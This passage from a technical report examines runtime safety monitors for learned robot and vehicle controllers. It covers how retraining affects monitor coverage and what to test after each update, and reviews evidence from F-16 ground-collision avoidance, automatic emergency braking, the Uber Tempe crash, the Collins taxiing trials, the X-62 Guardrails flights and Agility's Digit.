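The proof for the braking robot covers every command within the robot's acceleration limits, so PB1 stays the same if the retrained network's commands stay within those limits. The bound also doesn't depend on coverage, because it is calculated as if an imperfect monitor caught no failures.

Engineers cannot claim that a monitor might be perfect if it misses some hazards because of its sensors or the machine's physics. Terrosi's monitor, for example, missed about a quarter of the crashes even at its best. To get any credit for such a monitor, engineers have to count its known gaps in M1, the term that covers shared faults, and retraining the controller can change M1.

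Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor has perfect logic, FA is 10⁻³ per hour, and M1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour because of glass doors. Its coverage is 99%. If retraining cuts FA to 10⁻⁴ and M1 doesn't change, coverage drops to 91% but the accident rate stays the same. If the new network also takes shortcuts past glass doors and M1 rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the robot has five times as many accidents as before, even though the new controller would cause 85% fewer accidents than the old one if neither had a monitor.

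An update can also invalidate the physical assumptions of a proof. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel et al., 2026) varied the mass and braking force of a simulated vehicle without adjusting its shield. The vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when it was heavier or had weaker brakes than the shield assumed. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions without retraining the controller.

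For instance, if a new network lets the warehouse robot carry loads that double its total mass, the same braking force slows it at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, it then needs 5.92 m to stop for an approaching person, up from 3.32 m.

Some monitors also depend directly on the controller. A learned barrier certificate may apply only to the network it was trained for. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) retrains the controller and the certificate together in one of its systems.

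### What to measure after each update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also calls for joint checks when the monitor or fallback changes. If a proof covers every command, engineers only have to confirm that its assumptions still hold.

| What to check | How retraining can change it | Possible test |
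|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the proof | Higher speeds, heavier loads, new places | Compare the new limits with those in the proof, and repeat the brake tests |
| Reaction time | A larger network may delay a monitor on the same chip | Measure the slowest reaction under full load |
| Controller failures without the monitor | The network may improve or become dependent | Simulate it with the monitor switched off |
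| Missed hazards | The remaining failures may be harder to detect | Replay the new failures with realistic sensor data, and test known gaps such as glass |
| False alarms | The network may drive closer to the monitor's limits | Count interventions and inspect a sample |

Replaying the old network's failures measures how well the monitor covered that network, so it is not enough to evaluate the monitor after retraining. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the number and the share of failures missed, along with tests close to the boundary between success and failure.

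The number of interventions is hard to interpret by itself. In Stolz's simulation, a lighter vehicle needed more interventions but reached its goal about as often or more often. Fewer interventions can mean that the network has improved, or that it now fails where the monitor doesn't detect it. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

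The better the controller, the longer it takes to measure coverage. If the monitor prevents 28 of 40 would-be crashes, its true coverage could be between about 55% and 82%. At one dangerous controller failure per 1,000 hours, 20 robots running day and night need 83 days to produce 40 failures. A developer who retrains the network every month would replace it before finishing the measurement. Simulation is faster, but it has to include realistic sensor errors. Developers can also reduce retesting by keeping the robot's top speed, maximum load and permitted routes fixed when they retrain the network.

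## What do trials and service records show?

The best records come from F-16s and ordinary cars, where an automatic safeguard corrects the mistakes of a human pilot or driver. They show that these safeguards can prevent many accidents. The evidence for learned controllers with a formally verified monitor is mostly short demonstrations, few of which report numbers.

| Case | Main controller | Formal proof cited for the monitor | Comparison |
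|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance on F-16s | Human pilot | None | None, only a count of aircraft judged to have been saved |
| Automatic emergency braking | Human driver | None | Cars with and without the system |
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Automated driving software | None, and the built-in braking was off | Simulation of the crash with the braking on |
| Aircraft taxiing | Neural network, badly trained on purpose | Only for the parts that choose a monitor and a response | The same network with and without monitors |
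| Safety filter on a modified F-16 | Human pilot trying to break the limits | Yes, for a simplified model of the aircraft | The pilot's commands and what the aircraft did |
| Agility's Digit | The robot's own software | None | None |

### Ground-collision avoidance on F-16s

Tight turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness or become disoriented. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). This is the Simplex arrangement with a human as the main controller and one fixed manoeuvre as the fallback.

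The developers gave high priority to avoiding nuisance interventions, so they wanted recoveries to begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That timing leaves little room for errors in the terrain data or the predicted path.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. By the 3/N rule, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 pull-ups under similar conditions. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s.

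The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, publishes the latest official count. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, but the count is still strong evidence that the system works in service.

AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of accidents in which a pilot flies into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 deaths. The 11 saves alone are too few to confirm the 98% estimate. Even with no misses, they would only show with 95% confidence that the system prevents at least 76% of these accidents. Confirming 98% at the same confidence level would take about 150 saves without a miss.

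### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver does not react, has by far the largest service record. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the US government, linked equipment data for 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million police-reported crashes from 16 states. MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the project, reports that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%.

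| Type of crash | Cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | All models studied, 2015–2023 | 49% |
| Front-to-rear | 2015–2017 models | 46% |
| Front-to-rear | 2021–2023 models | 52% |
| Rear-end with injuries | 2021–2023 models | Nearly 60% |
| Single-vehicle frontal crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | Cars with pedestrian AEB | 9% |

The comparison by model year comes from Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. The improvement from 46% to 52% means that about 11% fewer crashes remain. The injury figure, the newest result, comes from PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*. AEB plausibly prevents injuries better than it prevents crashes, because braking helps even when it comes too late to avoid the impact. A car that slows from 15 to 7 m/s before impact has lost 78% of its kinetic energy.

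The 9% figure, from *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, is a reason for caution about robots that work among people. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, often cross the road instead of moving along it, and can step out from behind something. A good record with vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar safeguard protects people on foot.

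These studies compare different cars and drivers, so if careful drivers were more likely to buy AEB, some of the reduction would be due to their driving. Crash reductions may also leave out part of the harm from false alarms. If a car with AEB brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, a count of cars that ran into the vehicle ahead would include the car behind but not the one with AEB.

False activations have led to recalls. In 2021, for example, Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars in the United States after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. The number of cars recalled doesn't show how often false alarms happen, because a recall includes every car that might have the fault, however rarely the fault appears.

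### The Tempe crash: a safeguard that was switched off

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last few seconds:

- 5.6 s before impact, the software detected her. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.
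- 1.2 s before impact, it recognised an emergency but held back from braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.
- 0.2 s before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed, as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. The safety operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's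 inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

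Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In many cases it only had to slow down enough for her to get out of the way.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results may be too favourable. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, so it would still have been moving at about 15 mph, rather than under 10. Even so, an impact at 15 mph is much less dangerous than one at 39 mph.

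The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber kept those systems available while its own software drove.

Proving that a monitor's logic is correct does not establish how often the monitor is running. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its operators bypass the monitor 1% of the time. The bypasses alone would add 10⁻⁵ missed hazards per hour, as many as all the shared faults in the earlier worked example. The Tempe crash also shows why designers have to decide early which commands control the brakes. Otherwise, switching off the safeguard can look like the simplest solution.

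### A learned taxiing system with bad training data

In 2020, the aerospace company Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance on an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images, and the steering followed that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

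- The GPS monitor calculates the aircraft's sideways position from its GPS velocity. It is the preferred source.
- The camera monitor finds the centre line with conventional image processing. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor calculates the position from measured accelerations when neither of the others works.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Its result helps decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

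The system selects the position monitor with the highest confidence, then chooses whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The engineers generated both the software for these two choices and a proof of its correctness from formal specifications. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the position estimates.

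To provoke failures, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The first network behaved unsafely without the monitors, but with them the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The system also intervened with the second network. Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed hazards or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

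The test was also favourable to these monitors, because unfamiliar light causes errors in the network but GPS and inertial sensors don't use light. A harder test would combine bad light with a loss of GPS, leaving only the camera and inertial monitors. The camera monitor might then fail along with the network, and the inertial monitor would quickly become inaccurate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in its measured sideways acceleration produces a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

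The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones with complex functions that nobody can fully verify. Its supporters hope that regulators will let manufacturers update these functions without recertifying the whole aircraft. But the experiments with retrained controllers showed that an unchanged monitor may not catch the same share of failures after an update.

### Newer flight trials

The Collins team next worked on aircraft collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses a route that keeps them far enough apart. The team also tried the system with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm cell to avoid, but the paper again gives no counts.

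A separate formal analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network found situations in which the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft that was already at the minimum distance. The monitor should catch this kind of failure. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) reports that Boeing demonstrated a learned avoidance system on a full-size aeroplane as well as in simulation. NASA has also used drones to test safety functions that run independently of an unverified autopilot (Ancel, 2024).

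The most detailed newer trial used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues installed a safety filter called Guardrails on the aircraft, and a human pilot tried to break the filter's limits on altitude, airspace and g-force.

For altitude and airspace, Guardrails simulates a fallback, a level 180° turn, from the aircraft's current state. It calculates the smallest safety margin h along that path and then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

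command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the filter starts to act. Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. If λ is 0.8, the pilot commands a roll of 40° per second toward a forbidden area and the fallback commands 10° per second the other way, the weighted commands are 8° per second in each direction. They cancel out, and the aircraft keeps its bank angle.

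This blend provably keeps the modelled aircraft in the recoverable set. But the model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and simplifies how the aircraft responds to commands.

The pilot flew 14 tests on five flights, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits but exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. A wider margin or a better model could prevent this. Near the altitude floor, the filter began to act earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the floor.

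Enforcing several limits at once can leave the filter few options. In one test, the filter banked the aircraft to 75° to keep it out of a forbidden area. Holding altitude at that angle takes a load factor of 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, and the limit was 4 g. At a steeper angle, the aircraft would have exceeded that limit or lost height.

The trial is good evidence that a filter with a proof can work on a fast, full-size aircraft. But 14 tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a filter that failed 19% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing all 14. A pilot pushing against known limits also makes different mistakes from a network that misreads an image. The X-62 can fly under AI control, so a natural next step would be to repeat the tests with a learned controller.

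### Where Digit stands

Wheeled warehouse robots such as Amazon's Proteus already drive among people, which puts them ahead of humanoids. Agility's humanoid Digit also does paid work, but Agility has announced more than the robot has done in service.

Agility has announced Digit 5, the version of its Digit robot meant to work without barriers. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) puts orders at $300 million, which shows that customers want such a robot but doesn't show that it is safe.

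Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier version of Digit passed a field inspection at a customer's e-commerce warehouse. A test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, carried out the inspection. The market blog New Market Pitch dates it to November 2025 in its *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. The result applies to that robot in that workplace and does not show that Digit 5 can work without barriers.

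Agility says it has built Digit "to comply with" standards such as ISO 13849 and ISO 10218. As of June 2026, an outside body had not yet given Digit final certification, according to Controls, Drives & Automation.

Customers for Agility's Digit robot include the logistics company GXO and a Toyota factory in Canada. According to New Market Pitch, every Digit in use in mid-2026 worked in a cage or a separate zone because the robot could not yet detect people. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was aiming for a version in early 2027 that could work safely alongside people.

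The existing record mostly shows how well barriers protect people from Digit. If Agility publishes what happens, the first months of operation without barriers will be more informative than all the earlier hours with them.

### Why these records say little about rare failures

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even 50,000 trips without a death would only support a death rate below about 1 in 17,000 trips. A test record that seems long can therefore easily be compatible with an unacceptable risk.

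The same problem gets worse as a fleet grows. If Digit had one serious accident per 100,000 hours, it would still have had a 52% chance of completing its first 65,000 hours without one. Agility now wants to make a fleet of 500 robots safe (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). At the same accident rate, 500 robots running day and night would have about 44 serious accidents a year.

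The effect of automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be measured in service only because millions of cars carry similar systems and drivers crash often. The study covered models from nine years. A robot maker has far fewer machines, and frequent retraining leaves it little time to measure any one version.

Safety records from systems with human operators don't transfer directly to robots. On the F-16, Auto GCAS protects pilots who lose consciousness, and its sensors work whether or not the pilot is awake. But when a robot's network misses a glass door, its monitor may miss the door too. The F-16 record is therefore good evidence for a simple, independent fallback, but it doesn't show what share of a network's failures a robot's monitor would catch.

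Published records also tend to list saves and successful tests without the figures needed to interpret them. For a robot fleet, operators would need to report operating hours, missed hazards, false alarms and the time the monitor was switched off, separately for each software version. They could also replay each intervention in simulation to check whether an accident would have followed. Together, these data would show relatively soon if a monitor was missing one hazard in ten, but they would not reveal a failure that happens once in a billion hours.
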